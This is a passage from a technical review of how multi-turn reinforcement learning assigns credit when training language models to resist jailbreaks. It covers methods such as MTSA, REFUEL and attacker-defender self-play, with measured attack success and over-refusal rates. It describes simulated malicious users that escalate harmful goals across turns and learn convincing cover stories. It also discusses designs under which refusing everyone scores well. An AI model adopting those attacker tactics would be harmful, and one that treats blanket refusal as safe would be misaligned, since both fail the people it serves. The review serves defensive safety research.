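| RedBench | DCR: 56.7% / 99.0% | 56.6% / 97.5% | 64.6% / 95.0% |
| HarmBench | DCR: 49.0% | 44.5% | 68.1% |

The robust version has the best defence rate on three datasets. On CARES-18k, it helps far more benign users than CAT, but its defence rate is 2.5 points lower. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the tests use five sets of 100 prompts. The robust version still fails in 31% to 38% of adversarial conversations.

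The critic that only estimates future reward has a much smaller lead. It beats the strongest competing method on just one dataset, by half a point, although no single competing method does as well across all four. Most of the robust version's lead therefore comes from the regret term, whose formula is in doubt.

This comparison doesn't include Zephyr without a critic, so it can't show how much DCGS improved the model. A second experiment tested GPT-5.4-mini with and without critics based on Zephyr, which chose among the model's guesses and replies. On CARES-18k, the robust version raised defence success from 45.9% to 75.5%, while benign completion fell from 99.0% to 96.2%. On WildJailbreak, defence rose from 48.3% to 71.3% and completion barely changed. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before it answered, without a critic, added only about 4 points on CARES-18k and 2.5 on WildJailbreak.

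So a small critic can make another company's model considerably safer without access to its weights, at least against these simulated users. The simulator appears to use the same kind of judges in testing as in training, which may favour DCGS over methods that weren't trained on those judges' scores. The defence rate on CARES-18k ranged from 58.4% to 65.3% depending on the safety classifier used in training. The method also worked with other base models, but with Llama the robust version completed only 74.4% of benign requests on WildJailbreak.

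### Does the gain come from credit across turns?

None of these results shows that passing credit back from later turns caused the improvement, because DCGS also makes the model consider the user's intent, generates several candidate replies and filters them with a trained scorer. A critic that predicted only the safety and helpfulness of the next reply might do just as well. It could even detect a malicious user from earlier turns, because its input would include the whole transcript.

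The appendix plots survival curves, which show the share of adversarial conversations without a harmful reply up to each turn. *Robust Critics* reports that the curve for DCGS stays highest throughout and declines more slowly than those for the other defences, but gives no figures. Safer individual replies would produce the same pattern, even if no reply affected a later one. For example, with a 5% risk of a harmful reply at each turn, 77% of conversations would have none in five turns, compared with 59% at a 10% risk.

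The appendix also compares ways of dividing reward among tokens within a single reply, and masking did better than giving every token equal credit or giving later tokens more. *Robust Critics* claims that critics that estimate future value outperform single-turn rewards, but it reports no test against a critic trained on immediate reward alone.

The missing test is to train the critics with $\gamma$ set to 0 in the first critic's target, which removes all credit from later turns and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. For the robust version, the regret critic would need the same change. The test would be easy to run, since training the critics takes about six hours on two GPUs. If defence success stayed near 75% with GPT-5.4-mini, the gain would come from better filtering of individual replies. If it fell back towards 46%, most of the gain would come from credit across turns.

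## How can the contribution of a single turn be measured directly?

The most direct way to measure a reply's contribution is to return to the point just before it and try two different replies. Both conversations then continue under the same rules, and the credit is the difference between their outcomes, which a critic only predicts.

In the five-turn example, a developer saves the conversation just after the user's first message. The developer then continues some copies of it with the question about purpose and others with the full answer. With enough copies, the average returns approach 0.71 and 0.455, so the question is worth 0.255 more than the full answer.

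### Comparing replies from the same state

Zhang writes this quantity, in slightly different notation, as

$$\Delta_t(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{t \leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{t \leftarrow a'}) \;\big|\; z_t \text{ matched},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\big]$$

Here $a$ is the reply the model gave at turn $t$, and $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a chosen reference distribution $q$. $R(\tau^{t \leftarrow a})$ is the outcome of a conversation with $a$ at that turn. The state $z_t$ includes everything before the turn that affects what follows, even if it isn't in the transcript. The symbol $\rho$ covers everything after the turn: the policy for later replies, the number of turns, the scoring and the sources of chance.

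A turn's credit depends on the reference it is compared with. The question at turn one is worth 0.46 more than a refusal, 0.255 more than a full answer, and about 0.13 more than a policy that asks half the time and answers in full otherwise. When the reference is the policy itself, this credit is the advantage.

A turn's contribution also depends on the policy followed at later turns. If the defender caught every harmful request later, the question would be worth 0.045 less than the full answer, because it would only put off a few benign users.

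Zhang proves that the average difference between the branches is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_t$ if both branches start from the same restored state, both replies are possible in that state, and both branches share the same $\rho$. The branches don't need to use the same random numbers, because sharing them affects only the noise in the estimate.

### Why the transcript isn't enough

Feeding the transcript back into the model doesn't fully restore even the model's own state, because recomputing the intermediate calculations it stored while writing can give slightly different numbers. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measured the effect on credit for single tokens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Estimates from re-fed text disagreed with those from the exact saved state in 33.8% of 636 cases, although only 3.9% reversed sign. Repeating the saved-state procedure also produced disagreement in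 15.1% of cases. Whole replies usually differ much more than single tokens, so this is probably a minor problem for turns.

The user is harder to restore. A person who has read the first reply can't forget it and react afresh to another one. Asking a second person to continue from the same transcript doesn't help much, because that person may have a different reason for asking.

A developer can restore a simulated user only by saving its hidden state as well as the transcript. The hidden state may include the user's identity, purpose and private notes about its plans. If the simulator receives only the transcript, it has to generate a new purpose, and it may generate harmless ones more often than they occur in the training mix. In the five-turn example, if every new user were benign, the full answer would appear 0.05 better than the question, when it is actually 0.255 worse.

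### The cost of branching

Assigning credit in one conversation takes $5 \times 3 \times 20 = 300$ rollouts when testing three replies at each of five turns, with twenty continuations per reply. If the conversation always ends with the fifth reply, the last turn needs no continuations and the total falls to 240.

Even 300 rollouts would give a poor estimate for the first turn. Given the variances calculated earlier, the standard error of the difference between a question and a full answer is about 0.55 after twenty continuations of each, more than twice the true difference. Branching at every turn with the 370 continuations per reply calculated earlier would take 5,550 rollouts.

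One way to reduce the sampling needed is to branch at a few points and use the results to train a critic for the rest. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called FACTOR, which restores two points in a trajectory and runs four continuations from each. Compared with a similar method that gave every action the same credit, FACTOR raised success rates by 2.2 percentage points on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 2.4 on WebShop (online shopping) and 4.2 on ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). It needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment but only 1.25 times as much training time. The other method still had lower success rates when given the same computing time.

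FACTOR's credits always add up to the advantage of the whole trajectory, even if the critic is wrong. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the credit for any single turn is right.

### What a credit score is evidence for

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers and sorts their methods by the unit that receives credit, from tokens to whole agents, and by how they calculate it. The calculations use sampled continuations, learned value functions, language models as critics, game theory or information theory. But two methods in the same category can support very different claims, so the survey also ranks the evidence in four tiers:

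- comparisons from a restored state
- comparisons in logged data that meet the two conditions given earlier
- a model's guess about what would have happened
- scores that only predict or stand in for the outcome

To stop claims from going beyond the evidence, Zhang proposes a "CA-ID Card" on which researchers state what their credit score measures. For the first reply in the phone example, it might read:

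| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and comparison | The whole reply at turn one, compared with a full answer |
| State | The transcript plus the simulated user's saved purpose |
| Source of the alternative | A real run from the saved state |
| What follows | The current defender, up to five turns, the same judge |
| Support and uncertainty | The defender sometimes gives both replies; 370 continuations of each, with an error range |
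| Use in training | The advantage for every token in the reply |

No independent researchers have yet tested whether the card improves published claims. Some check is needed, because only 10 of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in detail reported repeated training runs.

Comparisons from a restored state can also test methods that use less compute. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) checks credit estimates for teams of language models against 16 continuations sampled separately from those used to make the estimates. If the same continuations were used for both, an estimate could match them without being accurate.

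### Redistributing the final outcome

*RUDDER* (2018) avoids branching by training a network to predict the final return from an unfinished trajectory. The credit for each step is the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = \hat{R}(s_{0:t}) - \hat{R}(s_{0:t-1})$$

This resembles the one-step error of a critic, but the network learns from completed returns instead of its own later estimates, so a long delay matters less. On an artificial task, RUDDER's learning time rose by about 9% as the delay grew from 10 to 35, while the learning time of a method that used full returns more than quadrupled.

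This method also assumes that a change in the prediction reflects the effect of the reply. As with a critic, the change may instead reflect something the user has just revealed. The network may also rely on clues that accompany harm without causing it, such as a topic that malicious users often raise.

Later methods learn a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the final return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides the return equally among the steps, as in Minsky's simplest scheme.

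### Working backwards from the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) asks how likely the model was to have chosen an action, given what happened later. If the outcome makes the action no more or less likely, the action gets no credit. When the later information is the return, the advantage is

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, G)}\right) G \;\middle|\; s, a\right]$$

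where $\pi$ is the probability of the action beforehand and $h$ is its probability once the return $G$ is known. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that $h$ can be learned as an ordinary prediction problem, from pairs of earlier and later states.

Suppose the defender answers in full half the time and asks a question half the time. As calculated earlier, 80% of harmful endings follow a full answer. A full answer that leads to harm gets a credit of $(1 - 0.5/0.8) \times (-10) = -3.75$. A question that leads to harm gets $(1 - 0.5/0.2) \times (-10) = +15$, because harm is unusual after a question. Averaged over all outcomes, the credit is −0.13 for a full answer and +0.13 for a question, which are the correct advantages.

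This version is sensitive to errors in estimating rare events. If the network estimated that 10% of harmful endings followed a question instead of 20%, the credit would rise from +15 to +40, and the question's average advantage would be about three times too high. The method avoids the computation that branching requires, but it relies on $h$ being accurate, and $h$ has few harmful endings to learn from.

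One newer method, HCAPO, has a language model read the finished conversation and suggest what might have happened if the replies had been different. Zhang puts the resulting scores in the tier for model guesses, because knowing how a conversation ended isn't enough to tell whether a bad outcome came from a bad decision or bad luck.

### Removing a turn

Another option is to remove one reply, or replace it with a neutral sentence, and see how much the outcome changes. This needs only one extra comparison per turn. Li and colleagues did this by replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged".

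But this method assumes that the user's later messages would have been the same without the deleted reply. Suppose the model asks whose phone it is and the user answers that it belongs to a former partner. If one deletes the question but keeps the answer, the model still has the crucial fact at turn five. The question then appears to have contributed nothing, although the user wouldn't have revealed the fact without it.

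Measuring a reply's contribution by removing it can also give misleading totals when replies work together. In the earlier case of a harm assembled from five replies, removing any one prevents the harm, so each reply gets all the blame. If two replies supply the same piece, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any blame.

### Dividing shared credit

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, credits each reply with the average change it makes when it joins those already present, taken over every order in which the replies could be added. *SAVOIR* (2026) applies this idea to the utterances in a dialogue.

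For example, suppose reply 1 explains how to turn on location sharing for a second phone, reply 2 repeats the explanation, and reply 3 explains how to hide it. The conversation gets a penalty of 10 if the user receives both pieces of information, and 0 otherwise.

| Order of adding replies | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
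| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | −1.67 | −1.67 | −6.67 |

The averages add up to the full penalty. Removing one reply at a time would give 0, 0 and −10, missing the contribution of the first two. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which assigns credit among several cooperating agents, uses the simpler removal score to approximate the Shapley value. That approximation is poor when contributions overlap, as they do here.

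A turn's Shapley value can differ from its advantage, though. Once the user has the first explanation, declining at turn three would avoid the whole penalty of 10, but the Shapley value assigns that turn only 6.67. It also blames the first two replies equally, even though the second added nothing new. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) proves, for its own version, that rewarding each action with its average Shapley value doesn't change which policy is best.

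The method also has to score conversations that never took place, such as one with the third reply but neither of the first two, and it is unclear what the user would have written in them. *SCAR* (2025) notes that an exact calculation covers $2^N$ combinations of $N$ units, which is 8 for three replies and about a million for twenty. SCAR reduces the number by grouping nearby pieces of text, which assumes that the grouping doesn't hide important combinations.

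### Grouping similar states

A developer may already have the data to compare actions if several trajectories pass through the same state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which compares actions taken at these shared states without extra rollouts or a critic. This works well in ALFWorld, where an agent often returns to the same room and over 65% of states recurred across trajectories.

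Conversations share their opening message but rarely match word for word afterwards, so *STAPO* (2026) groups free-text observations by similarity. This assumes that similar text means a similar situation, but *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) warns that even identical states can follow different amounts of progress. For example, two users might both ask how to turn off a notification, one after setting up a child's phone and the other after mentioning a former partner. Comparing the replies to these messages would mix the effect of the reply with the effect of the earlier conversation.

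### Mixing turn scores with the outcome

A developer can also score each turn separately and combine those scores with the final outcome. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, do this in a version of GRPO called MT-GRPO. For turn $k$ of $K$, the advantage is

$$A_{(k)} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k} A^{I}_{(l)} + \alpha^{K-k} A^{O}$$

where $A^{I}$ compares the turn's score with those of other replies sampled from the same state, $A^{O}$ compares the final outcomes, and $\alpha$ reduces the weight of later terms.

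Qwen2.5-7B was trained to search Wikipedia at the first turn and answer a question at the second. With MT-GRPO, it gave the exact answer 50.1% of the time. With GRPO and the same kinds of reward merged into one number per trajectory, it scored 33.5%, so keeping the rewards separate seems to have helped. With GRPO and only the outcome reward, it stopped using the search tool and scored 0%, compared with 4.7% before training. That run failed altogether, so it is a weak baseline.

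MT-GRPO needs much more compute for longer conversations because it samples a group of replies at every turn except the last. For $K$ turns and groups of size $G$, it needs $G^{K-1}$ trajectories. With groups of eight, that is 8 for two turns and 4,096 for five. MT-GRPO also requires every conversation in a group to have the same number of turns.

Mixing the scores assumes that a turn's own score points in roughly the right direction. Suppose a full answer at turn one gets a turn advantage of +1 for being helpful, but the conversation ends in harm and gets an outcome advantage of −1.73. With $\alpha = 0.8$ over five turns, the outcome contributes only −0.71 at turn one. If the other turn scores add nothing, training will still make the full answer more likely.

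Wei and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained PPO on each turn as a separate example. These versions often earned high turn scores but gave fewer correct final answers.

### Separating a turn's score from its credit

*TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) tries to convert scores, which measure how good the current output is, into credit, which should measure what the turn contributed. It assumes that a verifier, such as a program that checks answers, scores every turn between 0 and 1. It then calculates credit in three ways.

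A turn gets credit for improving on the best earlier score, gets a little credit for preserving a solution that already works, and loses credit for breaking a working solution.

A turn that doesn't improve the score may still lead to a better answer later. TCPO therefore compares the best score that follows it with the average for other attempts that also didn't improve at that turn. Suppose an attempt scores 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 over three turns, while the other attempts that didn't improve at turn two later reached 0.5 on average. The second turn then gets a credit of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4.

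The stalled turn may have contributed little to that later success. For the stalled turns whose text was least probable under the model, TCPO samples eight alternatives from the same history and has the verifier score each one. If the scores differ, this comparison replaces the credit for delayed payoff. It takes much less computation than full branching because it stops after one reply.

Liao and colleagues tested each part on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The figures are the share of problems answered correctly in at least one of eight attempts.

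| Source of credit | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole trajectory | 56.6% | 27.9% |
| Score of each turn | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Change since the previous turn | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| Change from the best earlier score | 62.2% | 31.5% |
| Plus delayed payoff | 63.4% | 31.7% |
| Plus alternatives from the same history | 65.2% | 32.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from measuring immediate progress better. The term for delayed payoff adds 1.2 points in mathematics, or six problems out of 500, and 0.2 points in code. The alternatives add more and increase training time by only 3% to 5%. On AppWorld, where an agent uses simulated apps, TCPO completed 88.3% of development tasks, compared with 84.2% for GVPO, an earlier method that also uses verifier scores. On the hardest test set, TCPO led GVPO by only half a point.

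In a safety conversation, the one-step comparison could wrongly penalize a clarifying question. If TCPO sampled direct answers as alternatives, a judge shown only one reply would probably score them higher than the question. The question would then get negative credit, which would replace any positive credit for what it prevented later.

### Is it worth finding the right turn?

Spreading credit evenly can work better than concentrating it on the turns that seem important. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained customer service agents on simulated retail tasks. They trained every version on the same batch of conversations and changed only how the advantage was divided among the turns.

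The agent scored 0.563 on held-out tasks when every turn received the same advantage, and 0.510 when training concentrated credit on turns that visibly changed the database. Concentrating credit on random turns gave 0.513, so choosing turns by visible progress was no better than chance. Both ways of concentrating credit scored slightly below the untrained agent's 0.522.

In 98% of the conversations, the visible progress occurred at a single turn, usually the final update to the database. But success required five to eight steps, including looking up the customer and the order. Assigning the credit to that single turn left most of the necessary steps with none. A safety judge that detects harm only at turn five could cause the same problem.

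These results come from a single training update, so they don't show what would happen over a full training run. FACTOR's results also suggest that it can matter which actions receive credit, since shuffling its credits among actions lowered success on ScienceWorld by 4 points. A plausible reason for the difference is that FACTOR used continuations to help estimate credit for every action, whereas the retail signal covered only actions that changed the database. A new method should at least beat both an even split of credit and a random assignment of its own credits.

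### When a judge replaces the verifier

Most of these experiments had a reliable way to check success, such as a correct answer, a set of software tests or the final state of a simulated app. In conversational safety, a language model or a person usually judges whether a reply was harmful.

A judge's mistakes make small differences harder to detect. In the five-turn example, harm follows 4% of full answers and 1% of questions. If a judge mislabels 5% of harmful conversations and 5% of safe ones at random, the measured rates become 8.6% and 5.9%. Detecting the difference in harm then takes about 3.4 times as many conversations. If the judge's mistakes depend on the reply, for instance because it rates any question as cautious, collecting more conversations won't remove the bias.

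A language model judge can still help. Wei and colleagues also trained a search agent with PPO, and having a language model score each turn raised the agent's average accuracy from 43.2% with outcome rewards alone to 44.7%. However, the outcome in this task was still an answer that could be checked.

Safety also lacks a steady measure of progress. A program may pass two tests, then five, then all ten, but a conversation can be safe for four turns and fail at the fifth. If a judge gave every safe reply a score of 1, TCPO would count the conversation as solved after turn one. TCPO measures delayed payoff only before success, so it would never measure it here. A full answer and a question would get the same credit at turn one, and turn five would get all the blame for later harm.

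Its focus on the best later score is also unsuitable, because a good reply at turn five can't take back dangerous information given at turn four. Zhang describes PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning that values a step by the worst score that follows. That rule fits safety better, but on its own it would reward refusing everyone.

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) applies turn scores directly to defence. A judge model rates the helpfulness and safety of every reply, and training weights each turn according to how much its safety ratings vary between sampled conversations. This variation shows where the defender behaves inconsistently, which may not be where its choice matters most. At turn one of the phone example, asking, answering and refusing could all get the same safety rating, so the variation would be zero even though asking at that turn prevents three quarters of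 the later harm.

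## How do methods train on simulated conversations with an adapting opponent?

Methods can also train a defender by comparing two of its replies to the same conversation history. The defender and a simulated user continue the conversation from each reply to the end, and training favours the reply whose conversation ended better. This requires a simulated user that reacts to what the defender writes, but no critic or score for each turn. In safety training, the simulated user is often an opponent that also learns.

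### Comparing conversations instead of replies

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater who sees only two candidate replies often can't tell which is better, because the answer depends on how the conversation continues. They therefore use preferences between whole conversations that share an opening.

Their goal is a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of these comparisons:

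$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The action value of a reply becomes the probability that the finished conversation $\tau$ beats one held by a comparison policy $\pi'$. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, this is

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[P(\tau \succ \pi') \mid s_t, a_t\big]$$

The comparison policy $\pi'$ starts from the opening message, not from $s_t$, so a reply has to do well against conversations that took a different path from the beginning. MTPO uses the current policy as $\pi'$, so the model competes against itself, while the simulated user doesn't learn. Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the policy they want, but only when the program can store a separate entry for every state, which is impossible in dialogue.

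Lang and colleagues tested MTPO on a teacher model that explained topics to a simulated student. The MTPO-trained teacher won 61% of comparisons with a model trained on ratings of single replies. A second baseline rated pairs of replies after continuing both conversations to the end. This should have captured the long-term effects, but it did no better than the first baseline, and MTPO beat it 60% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that the second baseline's estimates became biased as the policy changed during training. Language models supplied all the preferences, so the results don't show what human students would prefer.

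A preference records which conversation was better but not by how much, which is a serious drawback when harm is rare. In the five-turn example, when a conversation that began with a question is compared with one that began with a full answer, the first ends better in 12.5% of pairs, the second in 16.3%, and the rest are ties. Training on these preferences would favour the full answer, even though its average return is 0.255 lower, because a harmful ending counts as one loss, the same as an unhelpful one.

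### Regressing on the difference in return

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called REFUEL. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, then writes two independent replies, $a$ and $a'$. It finishes both conversations, and a reward model scores each as a whole. REFUEL uses the size of the difference between the two scores, not just which is higher.

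The method starts from a common compromise, which is to raise the expected return without moving far from the current policy $\pi_k$. The best policy under this compromise is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(s)$ would require a sum over every possible reply, but it is the same for both replies to one history. Taking logarithms and subtracting therefore removes it:

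$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a' \mid s)}{\pi_k(a' \mid s)}\right) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

Nobody knows the right-hand side, but the difference between the two final scores is an unbiased estimate of it. REFUEL trains the model to minimise the squared gap between the left-hand side and this estimate:

$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\pi_k(a' \mid s)}\right) - \big(R(\tau) - R(\tau')\big)\right]^2$$

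The mean minimises squared error, so over many pairs the left-hand side settles near the true difference in action value, which is 0.255 in the five-turn example. With $\eta = 1$, a perfect fit would multiply the odds of asking, relative to answering in full, by $e^{0.255} \approx 1.29$ in one round. REFUEL counts the −10 in full, so it favours asking, whereas plain preferences favour the full answer. The noise calculated earlier still applies, so REFUEL would need about 370 pairs for the difference to reach two standard errors.

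### Histories written by another policy

A simpler approach is to take stored conversations, treat everything before the last reply as context, and train only on that reply. But another policy wrote the earlier replies. Suppose the stored assistant always asked whose phone it was. A defender trained on those transcripts learns what to do at turn five once it knows the answer. If it doesn't ask the question itself, it will reach turn five without the answer, in a kind of conversation it never saw in training. Gao and colleagues call this covariate shift.

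Their experiments separate this problem from the benefit of counting later turns. All four versions below use the same kind of regression. The figures show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original Llama-3-8B's in conversations with a simulated user.

| Who wrote the earlier replies in training | What the training compares | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
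| Another policy | Last replies only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| The model itself | Last replies only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Another policy | Replies at any turn, by final outcome | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The model itself (REFUEL, second round) | Replies at any turn, by final outcome | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each change adds about 2.7 points to the average, and together they add about 5. REFUEL does worse at turn one than the version with neither change, so the gain comes from later turns. With 500 test prompts, each single-turn figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap between 57.8% and 58.6% could easily be due to chance.

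Gao and colleagues also tested REFUEL with scripted users, whose questions came from existing datasets. REFUEL again had the highest win rate, 79.6% on UltraInteract, compared with 73.4% for training on last replies with the model's own histories. A scripted user can't react, so this gain must come from how the model handles its own earlier replies. None of these tests measured safety.

### MTSA

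Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, apply REFUEL's regression to safety. A second language model plays a malicious user, and the two models train in alternation for three rounds. From the defender's side, each round has five steps:

1. The opponent pursues a harmful goal for up to five turns, and the defender replies. Each round uses 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.
2. The system produces a safer alternative to a harmful reply. In the first round, the defender is too unreliable to write one unaided, so a safety instruction guides the rewrite. In later rounds, the defender samples several replies of its own.
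3. The conversation continues from the new reply, with the opponent reacting to it.
4. A reward model scores the finished conversations for both harm and helpfulness, and the system pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.
5. The defender trains on these pairs with REFUEL's loss, where the difference in final scores is the target.

The opponent then trains on its own pairs of messages, with a reward for getting unsafe replies and varying its approach. It uses DPO, so only the ranking of its conversations affects training.

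If the defender gives harmful help at turn three, MTSA replaces that reply and credits the new one for everything that follows, including preventing a harmful request the opponent would have made later. But at least in the first round, MTSA starts from replies that are already harmful. In the phone example, the direct answer at turn two looks harmless, so MTSA wouldn't replace it and couldn't measure what asking a question there could have prevented. If the harm appears only at turn five, the replacement is the last reply, so there is no later outcome to credit it for.

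Pairing the best conversation with the worst also departs from REFUEL's reasoning. When the two conversations are independent samples, the difference in their scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the two replies. Choosing the extremes favors conversations whose endings went well or badly by chance, so the defender may learn a larger difference between the replies than exists.

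The effects on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, are still large. The first five rows show harmful outcomes, and the last shows wrongful refusals on the XSTest benchmark.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's own opponent, after its third round | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| First unfamiliar multi-turn attack | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Second unfamiliar multi-turn attack | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |
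| CoSafe | 41.2% | 27.6% | 21.8% | 18.8% |
| BeaverTails (single prompts) | 24.5% | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.5% |
| XSTest | 28.3% | 24.6% | 23.5% | 23.1% |

After three rounds, MART and HARM, two other methods that train in rounds against a simulated attacker, still failed against MTSA's opponent 48.5% and 52.5% of the time. That comparison favours MTSA because its defender had trained against earlier versions of the same opponent. The unfamiliar attacks are a fairer test, but Guo and colleagues report no results for MART or HARM on them. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

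The evidence on over-refusal is inconsistent, since the table shows fewer wrongful refusals but the text reports a 5.62% increase in the refusal rate. The harmless prompts probably limit over-refusal, but 37.5% of the starting prompts are attacks, far more than in ordinary use. That share is close to the 43% threshold in the five-turn example, above which refusing at turn one becomes the best policy.

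In the ablations, regression on future reward had a higher win rate for safety and helpfulness than supervised training, DPO or the related method IPO. These methods use different loss functions, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from counting later turns. A later controlled comparison tests MTSA against other ways of training a defender.

Another ablation let the opponent continue for eight turns. Its messages were most harmful at turn three, and by turn eight they were less harmful than at turn one. MTSA's defender therefore had little practice against an opponent that becomes dangerous late in a conversation. Continuing the conversations also requires MTSA to process more tokens than training on the last turn alone. The increase is 20% by the figures in the paper's table, although the text gives 17%.

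### What changes when the opponent learns

With a fixed simulated user, the same reply to the same history always leads to the same distribution of next messages. An opponent that learns changes this distribution. If $\mu_k$ is the opponent's policy in round $k$, then

$$u_{t+1} \sim \mu_k(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

and the action value depends on $\mu_k$ as well as on the defender's policy. A reply can gain or lose credit even though neither its wording nor anything the defender does later has changed.

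In the five-turn example, asking about purpose at turn one works because only 10% of malicious users then get harmful help. If the opponent learns to invent convincing purposes and this share rises to 40%, the value of asking falls from 0.71 to $0.81 - 0.40 = 0.41$, which is below the 0.455 for answering in full. Asking becomes the worse choice once the share passes 35.5%. A critic trained on conversations from before the opponent adapted would still assign asking the higher value.

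This also makes ArCHer's stored conversations less of an advantage, because they stay useful only while users respond in the same way. Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling avoided the problem because its simulated user didn't learn between conversations. MTSA collects new conversations in every round, so its credit only has to stay accurate until the next update.

### Safety training as a game

Self-play methods treat this moving target as a game. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both sides. As attacker it rewrites a request $x$, and as defender it gives a reply $y$, which a judge scores. The attacker tries to lower the score and the defender to raise it:

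$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that at such a point the defender's score is at least zero for any prompt, because the defender can always score zero by refusing. This result covers only safety as scored by the judge, and practical training may never reach an equilibrium.

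Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that this guarantee covers only the average score, so a defender could satisfy it with mostly good replies and an occasional harmful one. They use a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, under which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every reply it might give then scores at least zero. They also train separate models for the two roles, because opposite goals produce conflicting updates to shared parameters.

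In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a defender trained against a learning opponent was safer than one trained on a fixed set of attacks. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful replies 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. It still complied with benign prompts written to look suspicious 98.8% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 96.9% after self-play.

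Wen and colleagues found a different benefit in an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, where training against a learning attacker reduced over-refusal, although more attacks succeeded. The defender trained with their full method, which uses the learning attacker, complied with 94.5% of benign XSTest prompts, compared with 81.2% for a defender trained against a frozen attacker. Attack success was 19.8% with the full method and 12.7% with the frozen attacker.

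Like some earlier methods, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses one model as both attacker and defender, but it also stores past attempts and trains on them again. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as a third player, on the grounds that a fixed judge becomes unreliable as the other two improve. Both the reward and the opponent then change during training, and either change can make earlier credit assignments wrong.

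In the training games of Liu and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues, each game ends after one attacker prompt and one defender reply. No credit passes between turns, although *MAGIC* describes itself as a multi-turn framework. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains the same way and compares the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The multi-turn test makes ten attempts at each harmful goal.

| Defender | Single adversarial prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attempts that succeeded | Goals where at least one of ten attempts succeeded |
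|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5% | 50.7% | 94.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 25.5% | 50.4% | 89.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | 2.3% | 43.0% | 85.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.0% | 37.5% | 79.1% |

Training on single prompts nearly eliminated failures on single prompts, but attackers could still achieve most of their goals over multiple turns. Some of the training's effect does carry over to longer conversations. The last column looks especially bad because the attacker gets ten attempts, but more than a third of individual attempts still succeeded against the best defender. We can't tell from these tests whether self-play over whole conversations would do better.

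### When the opponent keeps repeating itself

An opponent rewarded for success tends to repeat whatever succeeds. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, probably because the defender learned to handle each one and forced the attacker to look for others.

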